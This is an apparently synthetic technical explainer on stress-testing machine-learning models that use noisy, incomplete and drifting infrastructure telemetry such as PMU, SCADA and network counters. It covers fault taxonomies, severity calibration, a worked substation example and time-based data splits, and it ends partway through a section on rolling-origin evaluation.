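# Testing machine-learning models on noisy, incomplete and changing telemetry from infrastructure

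## Telemetry and the models that read it

Telemetry is measurements that equipment sends automatically to another place for storage or use. Power grids, phone networks, water systems and data centres continuously produce measurements such as voltages, pressures, packet counts and processor temperatures. Operators used to watch most of this data on screens and compare it with fixed alarm limits. Many now also pass it to machine-learning models, which learn from past measurements to forecast demand, identify failing equipment, or estimate conditions in parts of a network without sensors.

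Engineers often train and compare such models on simulator output or on archived data that has already been cleaned. Live data is worse because sensors stick, clocks drift, radio links drop out, and technicians sometimes rewire cabinets without telling the data team. A stress test puts a model under specified adverse conditions like these and measures how its performance changes. Its designer has to know where the readings come from, because a worn voltage transformer damages data differently from a database that processes readings too aggressively, and a model may cope with only one of these problems.

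### The main kinds of telemetry

Much industrial equipment reports through SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). A central computer polls the equipment, typically every few seconds, and collects readings such as voltages, flows and switch positions. The values in one SCADA snapshot therefore come from slightly different moments.

Phasor measurement units (PMUs) report faster and time their measurements much more precisely. Using a clock synchronized by GPS, a PMU measures the size of an alternating voltage wave and its angle, which is how far through its cycle the wave is at a given instant. The size and angle together are called a phasor. PMUs commonly send 30 or 60 phasors a second. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted* (2026) cites a finding by NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, that these rates are too slow to capture the upper part of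 the sub-synchronous range, meaning the faster of the oscillations below the grid's own frequency.

Phone networks rely on counters. A base station adds up bytes, failed connections or retransmissions over an interval and reports the total. Mehrnia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give 1 to 15 minutes as example intervals in *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks*, a survey of 151 studies. They warn that the totals can hide brief events such as a queue building up. A queue that fills and drains in two seconds occupies about 0.2 percent of a 15-minute interval.

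Computing services produce metrics, logs and traces. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (Pham, 2026) describes metrics as numbers sampled periodically (processor use, delay, error rate), logs as text messages that programs write while running, and traces as records that follow one request through every service that handles it. Collecting traces usually requires changing the services' source code, so traces are often incomplete. Pham adds a fourth kind, events, which record who did what to which resource and when.

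The choice of telemetry limits what any model can do. A meter where a data centre joins the grid measures total power, which is not always enough to determine why the total changed. According to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted*, a drop in workload and a switch to backup supply can look identical at that meter, at least in a simple steady-state model. More training will not help a model tell them apart if it receives only that meter's readings.

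### From sensor to prediction

Miller, Silverstein and colleagues (2017), in *PMU Data Quality*, traced grid measurements through thirteen points between the conductor and the final user and listed what degrades the data at each. A shorter, seven-step version fits most infrastructure: measurement, time-stamping, transmission, storage, gap filling, feature calculation and prediction.

Nobody wires a digital instrument straight to a high-voltage line. A transformer steps the voltage down, a cable carries the reduced signal to a cabinet, and a converter turns it into numbers. The transformer shifts both the size and the angle of the signal, and Miller and colleagues note that the shift itself changes with the weather, the season and the age of the equipment. Rytir, Wodecki and colleagues (2025), in *Power System Steady-State Estimation Revisited*, write the whole chain for a SCADA voltage as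 a sum:

measured value = true value × (1 + transformer error) + cable error + device error + network error

They treat the device error as random noise centred on zero, the cable error as noise centred on a nonzero value, and the network error as a mixture of several bell curves. They assume no distribution for corrupted readings, which can take any value. The usual shortcut, adding zero-centred noise to every channel, imitates little beyond the device error. Averaging over many readings reduces that kind of noise but doesn't remove a constant offset from a cable.

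Sampling can also make telemetry show events that never happened. *Applicability and Limitation Analysis of PMU Data and Phasor Concept* (2026) shows that when a PMU reports 30 frames a second, an oscillation at 40 cycles a second appears as one at 10 cycles a second, an effect called aliasing. Later steps cannot correct this from those frames alone, because a real oscillation at 10 cycles a second could produce the same frames.

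A PMU's time stamps become less accurate when it loses its GPS signal, because it falls back on an internal crystal clock that drifts. *Modeling of SCADA and PMU Measurement Chains* (2023) gives the example of a clock that gains or loses 0.15 microseconds every second. After ten minutes the error is 90 microseconds, or 1.94 degrees of angle on a 60 Hz grid. *Machine Learning-Based State Estimation for an Actual Transmission System* (Moshtagh, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026) converts the 1 percent total error that the IEEE standard allows a PMU into at most 0.573 degrees. The drifting clock exceeds that limit in about three minutes, although the measured voltage magnitude stays accurate. PMUs lost GPS five times a day on average between 2009 and 2012.

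When the signal comes back, the clock corrects itself and the angle can jump, which can easily be mistaken for a disturbance on the grid. *Understanding the complexity of frequency and phase angle fluctuations in power grids* (2026) had to remove such jumps from six months of PMU data, roughly a billion points. In *An Open-Access Repository of Synchrophasor Data Quality Examples*, Biswas, Yin and colleagues (2025) searched two years of data from several US utilities for real data faults, labelled and published them, and trained a classifier to tell clock errors from grid disturbances. Phone networks have a related problem, because different parts of the network may timestamp their measurements differently.

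In a grid, the stamped reading often passes next through a data concentrator, a computer that waits a limited time for all the readings with the same time stamp and forwards them as a set. A reading that arrives too late is lost to the live model even if a copy reaches the archive by another route, so an archive can be more complete than the stream the model had. Sometimes far more than one reading is lost. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations 2018 2020* mentions 521 voluntarily reported events from October 2013 to April 2019, nearly eight a month, in which a control room lost functions of its energy management system, the software that operators use to monitor and control the grid.

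Archive databases also damage telemetry by compressing, truncating and deleting it. Some compression schemes discard a value that barely differs from the one before, which makes the archive smoother than the live stream. Duplicates are easy to catch. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) treats two PMU frames as copies if they have the same identification header and time stamp. Wrong labels are harder to catch. Miller and colleagues describe a voltage sensor that an installer can place on either side of a line's circuit breaker. On the substation side, it may go on showing voltage after the line is out of service, so that an accurate reading is wrongly labelled "line voltage".

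PMU frames carry status flags that mark some missing or doubtful values, but *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* warns that the flags do not catch all bad data. Software then fills the gaps, and may use the last good value, an interpolation, a zero or an average. In a field trial of a grid state estimator, Moshtagh and colleagues used each channel's average from the training data. A filled value looks like any other number unless a separate marker travels with it.

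Ericsson's *The machine learning lifecycle* distinguishes lost readings from values that never existed. If nobody made a phone call during an interval, the average call length for that interval has no value, and any number filled in would be made up. Gaps can also make later readings unreliable. *Understanding the complexity of frequency and phase angle fluctuations in power grids* reports unstable values after hour-long gaps, and the researchers discarded the ten hours following each one. That is sensible for a study of grid physics, but in a test of a live model it would remove some of the hours that most need testing.

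Most models take features, such as sums, differences, rolling averages and the hour of the day, instead of raw readings. A single false spike can distort a 60-minute rolling average for an hour. Naive subtraction can also give the wrong difference between angles, turning a 2-degree move from 179 to −179 degrees into one of 358 degrees. Ericsson gives the example of a temperature feed that switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit without notice, so that a reading of 20 becomes 68. The live code may also calculate a feature differently from the training code.

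Last, the model outputs a number. It will usually do this for any input of the right shape, even if the values are meaningless. A number that arrives too late is useless, however accurate it is. At 30 PMU frames a second, a model that must produce an output for every frame has about 33 milliseconds for each.

### What the models do

Mehrnia and colleagues describe two of the common tasks with one formula. At time t, the model takes the current readings and some earlier ones and predicts a quantity at time t + τ. The task is forecasting when τ is greater than zero and estimation when τ is zero. Estimation means working out the present value from partial or noisy measurements.

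In a power grid, the state to estimate is the size and angle of the voltage at every bus (a junction where lines, generators or loads connect). Conventional estimators search for the state that best fits the measurements under the equations of the network, while learned estimators map measurements directly to a state. A tester can check a one-hour forecast against a meter reading an hour later, but may never learn the exact voltage at a bus without a sensor. The estimate for that bus then has to be compared with a simulation or another estimate.

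Anomaly detection, the third task, means flagging behaviour that departs from normal. A very simple detector flags any value more than three standard deviations above the average. Pham distinguishes between a fault, which is a root cause such as a memory leak, a failure, which is a service's inability to do its job, and an anomaly, which is an observable symptom. Sensor faults complicate detection because the data is abnormal but the monitored equipment is fine. A maintenance team might want an alarm in this case and a control room might not, so the tester has to decide whether the detector should raise one before counting false alarms.

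### Drift, noise and robustness

A series of measurements is stationary if its statistical properties, such as its average, its spread and the correlation between successive values, stay the same over time. Electricity load is not stationary, because it rises in the evening and in cold winters. Training a model still relies on a similar assumption, that live data will resemble the training data once the model has accounted for factors such as the hour and the temperature.

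That resemblance can fail in two ways. Tziouvaras, Bertalanič and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Learning Approach to Feature Drift Detection in Wireless Networks*, split the joint distribution of inputs X and target y into two factors:

P(X, y) = P(X) × P(y | X)

A change in inputs alters P(X), how often each input occurs, but not P(y | X), the relation between inputs and target. For example, a heat wave may bring temperatures that were rare in the training data, while people use their air conditioners as they always did at such temperatures. Concept drift alters P(y | X). If thousands of homes replace gas boilers with heat pumps, the same cold morning brings more load, and even a model that had learned the old relation perfectly would be wrong.

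Real cases do not always fit one category. Tziouvaras and colleagues measured one radio link in winter and again in spring. Signal strength ranged from −102 to −78 dBm in winter and from −108 to −82 dBm in spring, when leaves weakened the signal. They classify this as a change in inputs. But their model infers a transmitter's position from signal strength, and if the same position now gives a weaker signal, the relation between the two has probably changed too. That would count as concept drift under an alternative definition they quote. Ericsson uses "concept drift" more loosely still, for gradual drift between the training and live distributions. A claim that a model "handles drift" is therefore ambiguous unless the tester says which kind they tried.

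Noise is random scatter in readings around the true value, and bias is a lasting offset from it. Missing data are readings that never arrive or arrive too late to use. A model is robust to a fault if its error grows little while the fault is present, so a claim of robustness needs to specify the faults and their strengths. In *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) say that a small loss of accuracy on their benchmark supports a claim of robustness only within the scenarios they tested.

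### Notation for a fault test

The same benchmark supplies a convenient notation. Let x be the input window, the stretch of recent readings that the model f receives, and let y be the target. A fault operator T takes a window and returns a damaged copy, with a severity s from 0 (harmless) to 1 (the strongest fault in the test). Then, averaging over many windows:

clean error = average error of f(x) against y

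fault-time error = average error of f(T(x)) against y

The target y is the same in both lines because a stuck meter does not change how much electricity people will use in an hour. Any difference between the two errors therefore comes from the damaged input. Windmann and colleagues apply eight faults in this way, which affect the values, timing or availability of readings. The effect of the severity s depends on the fault. At s = 1, their noise fault adds scatter as large as a channel's normal spread, while their missing-data fault removes half the window, so a severity of 0.5 can't be assumed to be equally bad for both.

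Keeping y fixed works only when the fault is confined to the measurements. If a circuit actually trips, the load changes too, and a tester who altered only x would score the model against load values that would not have occurred. These cases need recordings or simulations in which inputs and target change together.

The faults here are accidental, whereas an attacker can choose the channel, moment and value that do the most harm to a particular model. Testing against accidents means averaging the error over faults that chance might produce, while testing against attacks means searching for the T with the largest error among those within the attacker's reach. A good result against accidents is therefore weak evidence of safety against an attacker. Windmann and colleagues exclude attacks that depend on the model from their scored faults.

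### An invented substation

A substation rated at 60 MW might feed 40 measured circuits. Each circuit's meter sends one power reading a minute, so together the meters send 2,400 readings an hour and 57,600 a day. A model forecasts the total load one hour ahead, and the control room gets a warning whenever the forecast exceeds 57 MW, which is 95 percent of the rating.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the substation |
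| --- | --- | --- |
| x | input window | the last 60 minutes from 40 circuits, 2,400 readings |
| y | target | total load in MW, one hour after the window ends |
| f | model | the load forecaster |
| T | fault operator | for example, some circuits stop reporting and the database writes zeros |
| s | severity | for that fault, 0 is no circuits lost and 1 is 20 of the 40 |

Suppose the load in an hour will be 58.0 MW and the model, given clean data, forecasts 57.6 MW. The error is 0.4 MW, and the control room gets its warning. Now set s to 0.1, so that two circuits drop out for the whole window, and let each carry 1.5 MW. The total in the window is then 3 MW too low. A model that follows the recent total closely will forecast about 54.6 MW, an error of 3.4 MW, and the control room will get no warning. The degradation ratio is the error during the fault divided by the error on clean data, here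 8.5. A real test would average the errors over many windows.

On a quiet night with 35 MW of load, losing 3 MW from the window would lower the forecast by the same amount but change no decision. If the database had repeated each circuit's last good reading instead of recording zeros, and the load on those two circuits had stayed fairly steady, the forecast would hardly have moved.

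## What laboratory tests leave out and how to list it

### A field trial at a US utility

In 2026 Moshtagh and colleagues measured how much accuracy a grid model loses when its inputs no longer come from a simulator. They trained neural networks to estimate the voltage magnitude and angle at 1,493 buses of an unnamed US utility. Phasor measurement units (PMUs) measured only about 133 of the buses, or 9 percent, so the networks had to infer the other voltages from patterns in the training data.

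The training data came from a simulator because few real examples existed. The utility supplied two SCADA snapshots a day, at 2:00 and 2:30 p.m., and the grid's layout kept changing as crews switched lines in and out. About 70 snapshots, from 12 July to 15 August, shared one layout. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each load's past values, drew 25,000 random sets of loads from these distributions, and ran each set through a power-flow program, which calculates the voltages the loads would produce. The neural networks learned to estimate the simulated voltages across the grid from the simulated readings at the PMU sites, and received no real PMU readings until the trial.

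The researchers held back 15 percent of the simulated cases, or 3,750, for a first test. Then they ran the networks on recorded PMU data.

| Test data | Angle error, voltage inputs only | Angle error, voltage and current inputs | Magnitude error, voltage and current inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Held-out simulated cases | 0.042° | 0.041° | 0.202% |
| Field data | 1.274° | 0.851° | 0.396% |
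| Field data, after training on loads varied by 5% | 0.209° | 0.177° | 0.083% |

For the network that used voltage and current, the angle error rose 21-fold, to well above the PMU standard's limit of 0.573 degrees, while the magnitude error only doubled. The simulated test also showed little of how much the current readings would help with angles. The two networks had nearly the same angle error in simulation, but on field data the voltage-only network's error was about 50 percent higher.

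Moshtagh and colleagues give two main causes. Real readings contain sensor offsets, transformer calibration errors and operating conditions that the simulation lacked. The training loads also varied by about 5 to 35 percent, depending on the bus, which made the relation between readings and voltages harder to learn. When they varied the loads by only 5 percent around a single 2:30 snapshot, the angle error on field data fell to 0.177 degrees. This improvement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reference for most buses was also a 2:30 snapshot, apparently the same one. A network that always returned the snapshot's voltages, regardless of its inputs, would have scored almost perfectly.

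The networks also needed two corrections to their inputs. A neural network usually receives each reading as a number of standard deviations from that channel's average in the training data. Suppose a channel averaged 161.0 kV in simulation, with a standard deviation of 0.8 kV, and the real transformer reads 1.6 kV too high. Every field reading is then two standard deviations too high. The researchers avoided this by rescaling each channel with the statistics of its recent field readings, which cancels a constant offset. This would also cancel a real rise of 1.6 kV once it had lasted for the whole window of recent readings, so tests of a model with this correction should include sustained real changes.

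The second correction replaced any reading outside statistical bounds with a training average. It greatly reduced the errors at five buses where the researchers compared results with and without it. All the field errors in the table were calculated with this step and with earlier cleaning that removed missing, zero and stale readings, so they measure the combined performance of the network and its cleaning software.

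The trial was small, with about 300 readings per channel, taken once a second from 2:25 to 2:30 p.m. on 15 August. That date fell within the training period, and the grid layout was the same. The researchers didn't know the exact voltages, so they compared the estimates with other measurements. At buses with PMUs, they used the PMU reading, but the network had also received that reading as an input, so a sensor error could affect both the estimate and the reference. Across all buses, they compared the five-minute average with the SCADA snapshot, which is not exactly synchronized. Part of the 0.851-degree difference may be error in the reference. The researchers leave layout changes and extreme events to future work.

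### Why the simulated test missed the gap

The 3,750 held-out cases came from the same load curves, network model and power-flow program as the training cases, so any wrong line resistance in the network model would be in both sets. A held-out set a thousand times larger would have made the 0.041-degree figure more precise but provided no information about transformer offsets, because no simulated case had one.

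Simulated grid voltages also vary less than real ones. Idehen, Jang and Overbye (2019), in *PMU Data Feature Considerations for Realistic, Synthetic Data Generation*, plotted real and simulated voltages during a generator outage. The real voltages fluctuated constantly as loads and controls changed, while the simulated ones were mostly flat, even after the outage.

Adding random noise to test data is the usual shortcut, but it reproduces only some of the problems in real telemetry. Idehen and colleagues found that the noise in one minute of real frequency readings was almost independent from one frame to the next, so independent noise imitates that component fairly well. It does not imitate the clock drift, isolated outliers and gaps that the same dataset also contained. Zhao, Xu and Xue (2026) argue in *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* that real failures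 have a beginning, a duration and often a path from one channel to others, and that noise drawn separately for every reading cannot have this structure.

### Equal scores, different models

A good test score can mislead even when the training data match the real system. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data. This is a problem when those models behave differently under conditions missing from the held-out data.

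Two circuits at a substation might serve similar streets and always carry the same load. A model can calculate their total load by adding the two readings, doubling the first or doubling the second, and all three methods are exact on clean data. If the first meter then reads 1 MW too low, the errors are 1 MW, 2 MW and zero, respectively. Because the methods work equally well on clean data, which one the model learns may depend on its random starting weights.

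D'Amour and colleagues tested 50 image classifiers that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. On ordinary test images, the classifiers averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies, they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a classifier's score on the ordinary images poorly predicted its score on the distorted ones. The spread depended on the distortion, and when the researchers changed the brightness instead, the standard deviation was only 0.3 points.

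Models that forecast sensor data may vary less from seed to seed. Windmann and colleagues repeated their benchmark with three seeds and compared each model's worst degradation ratio. The ratio varied by no more than 0.118 in 18 of 20 combinations of model type and dataset. But three seeds are few, and the other two combinations varied more. The simplest precaution is to train several copies of a model, run the same stress tests on all of them and report the range. The utility trial reported one result for each type of network, so it is unclear how much of the difference between 0.851 and 1.274 degrees came from the current readings and how much from the seed.

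### Collecting the records

To find the conditions that a simulator leaves out, a tester has to look at the system itself. The best sources are incident reports, maintenance tickets, communication logs, the status flags that devices send, and gaps in the archive. Srivastava (2015) offers a checklist for PMUs that suits other equipment too:

- lost packets, late data and repeated values
- measurement bias
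- bad or missing time stamps, and loss of GPS
- wrong labels and improper device settings
- planned and unplanned outages
- poor server performance

Other fields can suggest faults to add. In *Physics-Aware Machine Learning for Seismic and Volcanic Signal Interpretation*, Thorossian (2026) mentions clipped signals, where the true value exceeds the sensor's range, and sets of channels that change over time.

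For each fault, the tester records how often it occurs, how long it lasts and what else was happening. Frequency and duration go in separate columns. Idehen and colleagues describe missing data with a drop-out rate (the number of lost readings divided by the number expected) and a gap size (the longest unbroken run of lost readings). At 30 frames a second, a PMU should send 54,000 frames in half an hour. A drop-out rate of 2 percent is 1,080 lost frames, which could be a single 36-second gap or 1,080 single-frame gaps. The single-frame gaps would barely affect a model that repeats the last good value, but the same model could be badly wrong by the end of the 36-second gap.

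The third column matters because faults are rarely spread evenly over time. Suppose that, over two years, a substation had nine episodes in which two or more circuits stopped reporting for about an hour. Its load exceeds 57 MW for 50 hours a year, or 0.57 percent of the time. If the episodes were unrelated to load, one would begin during those hours about once in 39 years. But suppose the radio cabinets overheat on hot afternoons, when air conditioners raise the load, and three of the nine episodes began during those high-load hours. That is 1.5 a year, nearly 60 times the rate expected if they were unrelated. Zhao and colleagues cite the Texas winter storm of February 2021, when load forecasters faced record heating demand, frozen generators and correlated sensor outages.

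Logs contain only the faults that somebody noticed. Device flags also miss some bad data, as *A multi criteria method for continuous PMU data quality evaluation* (2026) confirms for the Brazilian grid. A tester can estimate the missing share with a small audit. Suppose the log lists 12 stuck meters in two years. For a random sample of weeks, the tester compares the sum of the circuit readings with a separate meter on the main transformer and finds six stuck meters, only two of which are in the log. The log catches about a third of such faults, so the true number is probably nearer 36 than 12. Counts this small give only a rough estimate, but it is better than the uncorrected 12.

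Interviews with operators also reveal things that nobody writes down, such as which meters they ignore and which faults they clear with a restart. Specific questions help, such as when they last distrusted a reading, what happened to their screens in the last big storm, and what contractors have changed without telling them. People remember dramatic events more easily, so interviews are better for finding faults than for estimating how often they happen.

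### Sorting the faults

The same cause can damage data in several ways, and different causes can do the same damage. It is therefore easier to build tests from a list sorted by the effect on the data. Windmann and colleagues use three classes:

| Class | What goes wrong | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value | the number is wrong | bias, noise, spikes, clipping |
| Timing | the reading belongs to another moment or arrives late | wrong time stamp, delay, irregular sampling |
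| Availability | information is missing | lost packets, outages, stuck sensors |

A stuck sensor counts as an availability fault because its readings, though they keep arriving, repeat the same number and carry no new information. Loss of GPS is a timing fault, although it gives a state estimator a wrong angle. A wrong label is best treated as a value fault, since the model receives one channel's numbers under another channel's name. Poor server performance is a cause that can produce faults in more than one class. The cause should still have its own column, because it helps to predict which channels will fail together.

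The list also has to separate faulty measurements from real changes in the system. *Assessment of Impact of Data Quality on PMU Based Applications* (2015) points out that outliers in grid data can come from a failing sensor or from a genuine disturbance, and that no flag marks them. Independent measurements can often show which it is. If a circuit's reading drops from 3 MW to zero and the transformer's reading also falls by 3 MW, the circuit has probably lost its load. If the transformer's reading does not change, the circuit's meter is probably faulty. However, the total also stays the same when crews have moved the load to another circuit in the same substation, so the tester should check the neighbouring circuits and the switch positions before concluding that the meter is faulty.

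A tester who misclassifies a real change can spoil a test by keeping the old target when it should have changed, or by letting the cleaning software delete the event. The bad-data step in the utility trial flags readings outside bounds learned in training. A severe but genuine voltage drop could fall outside those bounds, and the software would then replace it with an average from ordinary operation. The test set should therefore include some recorded disturbances with their extreme values intact.

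### How common the faults are

Published figures for missing PMU data range from almost none to about a third. Hu and Cheng (2023), in *Synchrophasor System Data Quality*, reported on two years of archived US data from 188 PMUs, most of which lacked 5 to 20 percent of their data, and some more. The 123 PMUs that Idehen and colleagues examined were missing far less. Only 38 percent had any missing readings, three had lost more than 2 percent, and ten had a gap longer than three seconds. About 1 percent of the voltage-magnitude readings were outliers, excluding one PMU with more than 7 percent. But that sample lasted only 30 minutes, so it provides little evidence about outages that last for days.

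The average share of unusable data may also not match any actual device. Agrawal, Bilke and colleagues (2011) reported that about 10 of the California grid operator's 56 PMUs were typically out of order or out of sync, while the others delivered about 99.5 percent of their data. Overall, about 18 percent of the data was unusable. A test that removed 18 percent of readings at random from every PMU would imitate neither the faulty units nor the healthy ones. The presentation lists maintenance priorities among the causes, and a tester is more likely to learn about those priorities in an interview than from a fault log.

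Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Graph Neural Network with Auxiliary Task Learning*, write that 10 to 30 percent of phasor measurement unit (PMU) measurements in China Southern Power Grid are anomalous or missing in daily operation. They credit two earlier papers, but neither is primarily a survey of PMU faults. *Synchrophasor Recovery and Prediction*, by Yu, Hill and colleagues, presents a method for recovering and predicting grid states. *Topology and Admittance Estimation* (2021) studies how precisely anyone can infer a distribution grid's layout and electrical properties from measurements. The original survey remains unidentified, and Li and colleagues do not give its date, the number of PMUs or the definition of "anomalous". They also combine missing readings with wrong ones, which need different tests. The range is therefore a poor basis for deciding how severe to make test faults,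 though it is a reason to check one's own data.

Figures on how long faults last are scarcer. Huang, Li and colleagues found in *Data quality issues for synchrophasor applications Part I* that an average PMU lost GPS five times a day for an average of 6.7 seconds each time, a total of 34 seconds a day, or 0.04 percent of the time. They also studied four weeks of data loss in a separate network of frequency recorders, which plug into ordinary wall outlets and report over the public internet ten times a second. In 95 percent of losses, only one to three packets in a row were missing, at most 0.3 seconds of data. The losses often came with long delays, so a test that removes some packets but delivers the rest on time would be too easy.

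These numbers come from different decades and networks and use different definitions, so they cannot replace a count from the system that will run the model. They are most useful as a check on that count. If a utility's records show 0.1 percent missing data, its PMUs may be excellent, or its archive may be filling gaps without marking them.

### Setting severities from the records

A test should express severity as a quantity engineers recognize, such as minutes without data or megawatts of offset. Zhao and colleagues require this of every test parameter, partly so that the people who act on the results can understand them. A statistical distance between normal and disturbed data is a poor substitute. In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) tested forecasting models pretrained on many other time series, with no further training. The conditions ranked most severe by such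 distances did not harm the models most, and errors rose by up to 29 percent under the condition ranked least severe. Published benchmarks often use standard severity scales to make datasets comparable, but Windmann and colleagues leave calibration against recorded faults to each user.

Percentiles turn records into severities. The tester sorts the recorded episodes of one fault by size. The 95th percentile is the size that 95 percent of them do not exceed. If the fault occurs N times a year and the test uses the percentile p, written as a fraction, then:

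expected episodes per year worse than the test = N × (1 − p)

A substation with 200 gaps a year in single circuits should expect ten a year longer than the 95th percentile and one a year longer than the 99.5th. If a grid has 100 PMUs that each lose GPS five times a day, it has 182,500 losses a year, and more than 900 of them would exceed the 99.5th percentile. It is therefore better to decide first how many worse episodes a year are tolerable and then work out the percentile.

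Averages are especially misleading for faults whose harm grows with time. After an average GPS loss of 6.7 seconds, the drifting clock described earlier would cause an angle error of about 0.02 degrees, too small to matter for most purposes. After four minutes, the error would be 0.78 degrees, which is over the limit. Only about one loss in 1,100 in Huang and colleagues' histogram lasted longer than four minutes. A test that used the average duration would make losing GPS look harmless.

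Testing each fault at three levels of severity is a reasonable minimum. The median level shows how the model handles a typical case of the fault, and the level exceeded about once a year shows what its users will eventually face. A third level, beyond anything on record, shows whether the error grows steadily or suddenly jumps. Where a fault has two dimensions, such as the number of circuits and the duration, the tester should use pairs of values that occurred together, because combining the worst value of each may produce an episode that the equipment could never cause.

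### When records are thin

Rare faults leave few recorded episodes, and the worst of them may be quite mild. If the episodes are independent, the chance that the worst of n exceeds percentile p, written as a fraction, is 1 − pⁿ. With 12 episodes, the longest has only a 46 percent chance of exceeding the 95th percentile. It takes 59 episodes to raise that chance to 95 percent, and 299 to do the same for the 99th percentile.

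If a fault has not occurred in T years of observation, a rough upper limit on its rate, at 95 percent confidence, is 3/T a year. Two years without a failure of a substation's only communication gateway are therefore compatible with a rate as high as 1.5 failures a year. Observing ten gateways for the same two years without a failure would lower the limit to 0.15 failures per gateway a year, provided that the gateways are similar.

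Similar equipment elsewhere is the first place to look for more data. For PMUs, IEEE Electrification (2021) names time sources and communications as the two main origins of unreliable data, so faults in these are a sensible starting point for a new installation with no history. Physical limits can help determine the size of a fault. A meter cannot report a value above its full scale, and a site with an eight-hour backup battery may stop reporting if a power cut lasts longer than that.

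A tester can also work backwards by raising the severity until the model's error becomes unacceptable, then asking operators whether such a fault is plausible. If a load forecaster fails only when readings from 30 of 40 circuits are missing, the exact frequency of small outages hardly matters, but if it fails when two are missing, better outage records are worth collecting. The tester should label severities that are based on judgement and replace them as data from real episodes accumulates.

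### Stating the limits and filling in the table

The finished list makes it possible to state the conditions under which the model is meant to work. D'Amour and colleagues use the word "contract" for an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a stress test can prove false. One for the substation's load forecaster might read:

*With a total load of 20 to 60 MW, the normal switching layout, no more than two circuits missing for up to an hour, and no reading more than five minutes late, the average forecast error stays below 1 MW.*

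The invented forecaster from the earlier example would probably fail to meet this contract, because its error reached 3.4 MW when two missing circuits were filled with zeros. The owner could then fix the gap filling or narrow the contract to exclude missing circuits. Narrowing the contract is honest, but the model may then be unavailable on the hot afternoons when control room staff most want a warning.

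Each limit should be one that the live system can check. Software can easily count missing circuits or measure a delay. It cannot directly detect that a meter reads 2 percent low, so a limit on bias is only useful alongside a check such as the comparison with the transformer meter. The contract should also list conditions that the tests did not cover. For the network in the utility trial, these would include every other grid layout and, for field data, every hour except mid-afternoon.

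A condition table for the substation, based on two invented years of records, could look like this:

| Condition | Class | Episodes in two years | Tends to coincide with | Severities to test | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One circuit stops reporting | Availability | 400 | storms | 4 minutes; 70 minutes | median; exceeded once a year |
| Several circuits stop reporting together | Availability | 9 | hot afternoons, high load | 2 circuits for 1 hour; 5 for 3 hours; 10 for 3 hours | median; worst recorded; judgement |
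| Meter repeats its last value | Availability | 12 logged, perhaps 36 in all | meter restarts | 9 hours; 6 days; 14 days | median; longest logged; judgement |
| Meter has the wrong scale setting | Value | 2 | meter replacement | half the true load for 3 weeks; for 5 weeks | both recorded cases |
| Readings arrive late | Timing | 150 | storms | 2 minutes; 25 minutes | median; exceeded once a year |
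| Crews move load here from a neighbouring substation | Real change | 8 | planned work in spring | 4 MW more; 9 MW more | median; largest recorded |
| Gateway fails and all 40 circuits go silent | Availability | 0 | unknown | 8 hours | operators' estimate |

The transferred load is the only fault in the table that requires the tester to change the target as well as the inputs. The most common fault, a single missing circuit, is probably among the least harmful, because one circuit carries about 1.5 MW and usually returns within minutes. The nine episodes with several missing circuits deserve more testing, because they tend to occur when the load is close to the 57 MW warning level. The wrong scale setting occurred only twice, but it lasted for weeks each time, long enough to enter the training data for the next version of the model.

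## Testing across seasons and lasting changes

The conditions in the substation's table last from minutes to weeks. Telemetry also changes over months and years, as the seasons change, customers buy new appliances and engineers replace equipment. To test a model against these slower changes, the tester has to train it on earlier data and score it on later data, but the most common way of splitting data does not separate it by date.

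### Why random splits leak the future

Many testers hold back a random fifth of the examples and train on the rest. With telemetry, this puts near-copies of the test examples into the training set. The substation's load forecaster gets a new example every minute, made from the last 60 minutes of readings, so two successive examples share 59 minutes and have almost the same target. In a random split, 96 percent of the test examples have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. A model could score well by memorising those neighbours, but when it makes a live forecast, the later ones don't exist yet.

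*Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) measured a similar leak in another field. Its models predict which lines of a program developers will remove soonest, and concordance is the share of pairs that a model puts in the right order. Concordance was 0.83 when the test lines came from different files, about 0.75 when lines added in the same batch of changes were kept on the same side of the split, and 0.72 when the test lines came later in time. Most of the false gain came from lines that were added together and tended to be kept or removed together. Readings from one storm are related in a similar way, so keeping whole storms on one side of the split would probably remove much of the leak, but not all of it.

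A forward test can also give worse results than a random split simply because its early rounds have less training data. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) controls for this by repeating the random split with training sets of the same sizes as in the forward test. Any remaining gap between the two tests is due to time. There was no gap on foreign-exchange data, so a tester should measure the leak instead of assuming it is large.

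Preparing the data before splitting it causes subtler leaks. *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (2025) found that cutting a record into input windows before splitting it made forecast errors look too small, particularly for longer forecasts. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) also warns about smoothing and normalising. For example, a noon reading smoothed with an average from 11:00 to 13:00 contains an hour of future data. Related channels can leak too. A neighbouring substation's July readings would reveal that month's heat wave to a model that should have no data after June. The tester should therefore cut every channel at the same date before doing anything else, and exclude readings that reached the archive too late for the live model to use.

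### Rolling-origin evaluation

Rolling-origin evaluation takes a model through recorded history in the order in which it would have lived through it. The origin is the date that separates past from future, and it moves forward during the test:

1. Choose an origin. Train the model on earlier data only, and calculate the scaling statistics, gap-filling averages and alarm thresholds from the same data.
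2. Leave a gap between the last training example and the origin, as long as the label delay, which is the time between making a prediction and learning the right answer.
3. Test the model on the period after the origin and record the error for that period.
4. Move the origin forward, update the model as its operators would, and repeat.

The gap has a simple formula:

last usable training example = origin − forecast horizon − time for the true value to arrive

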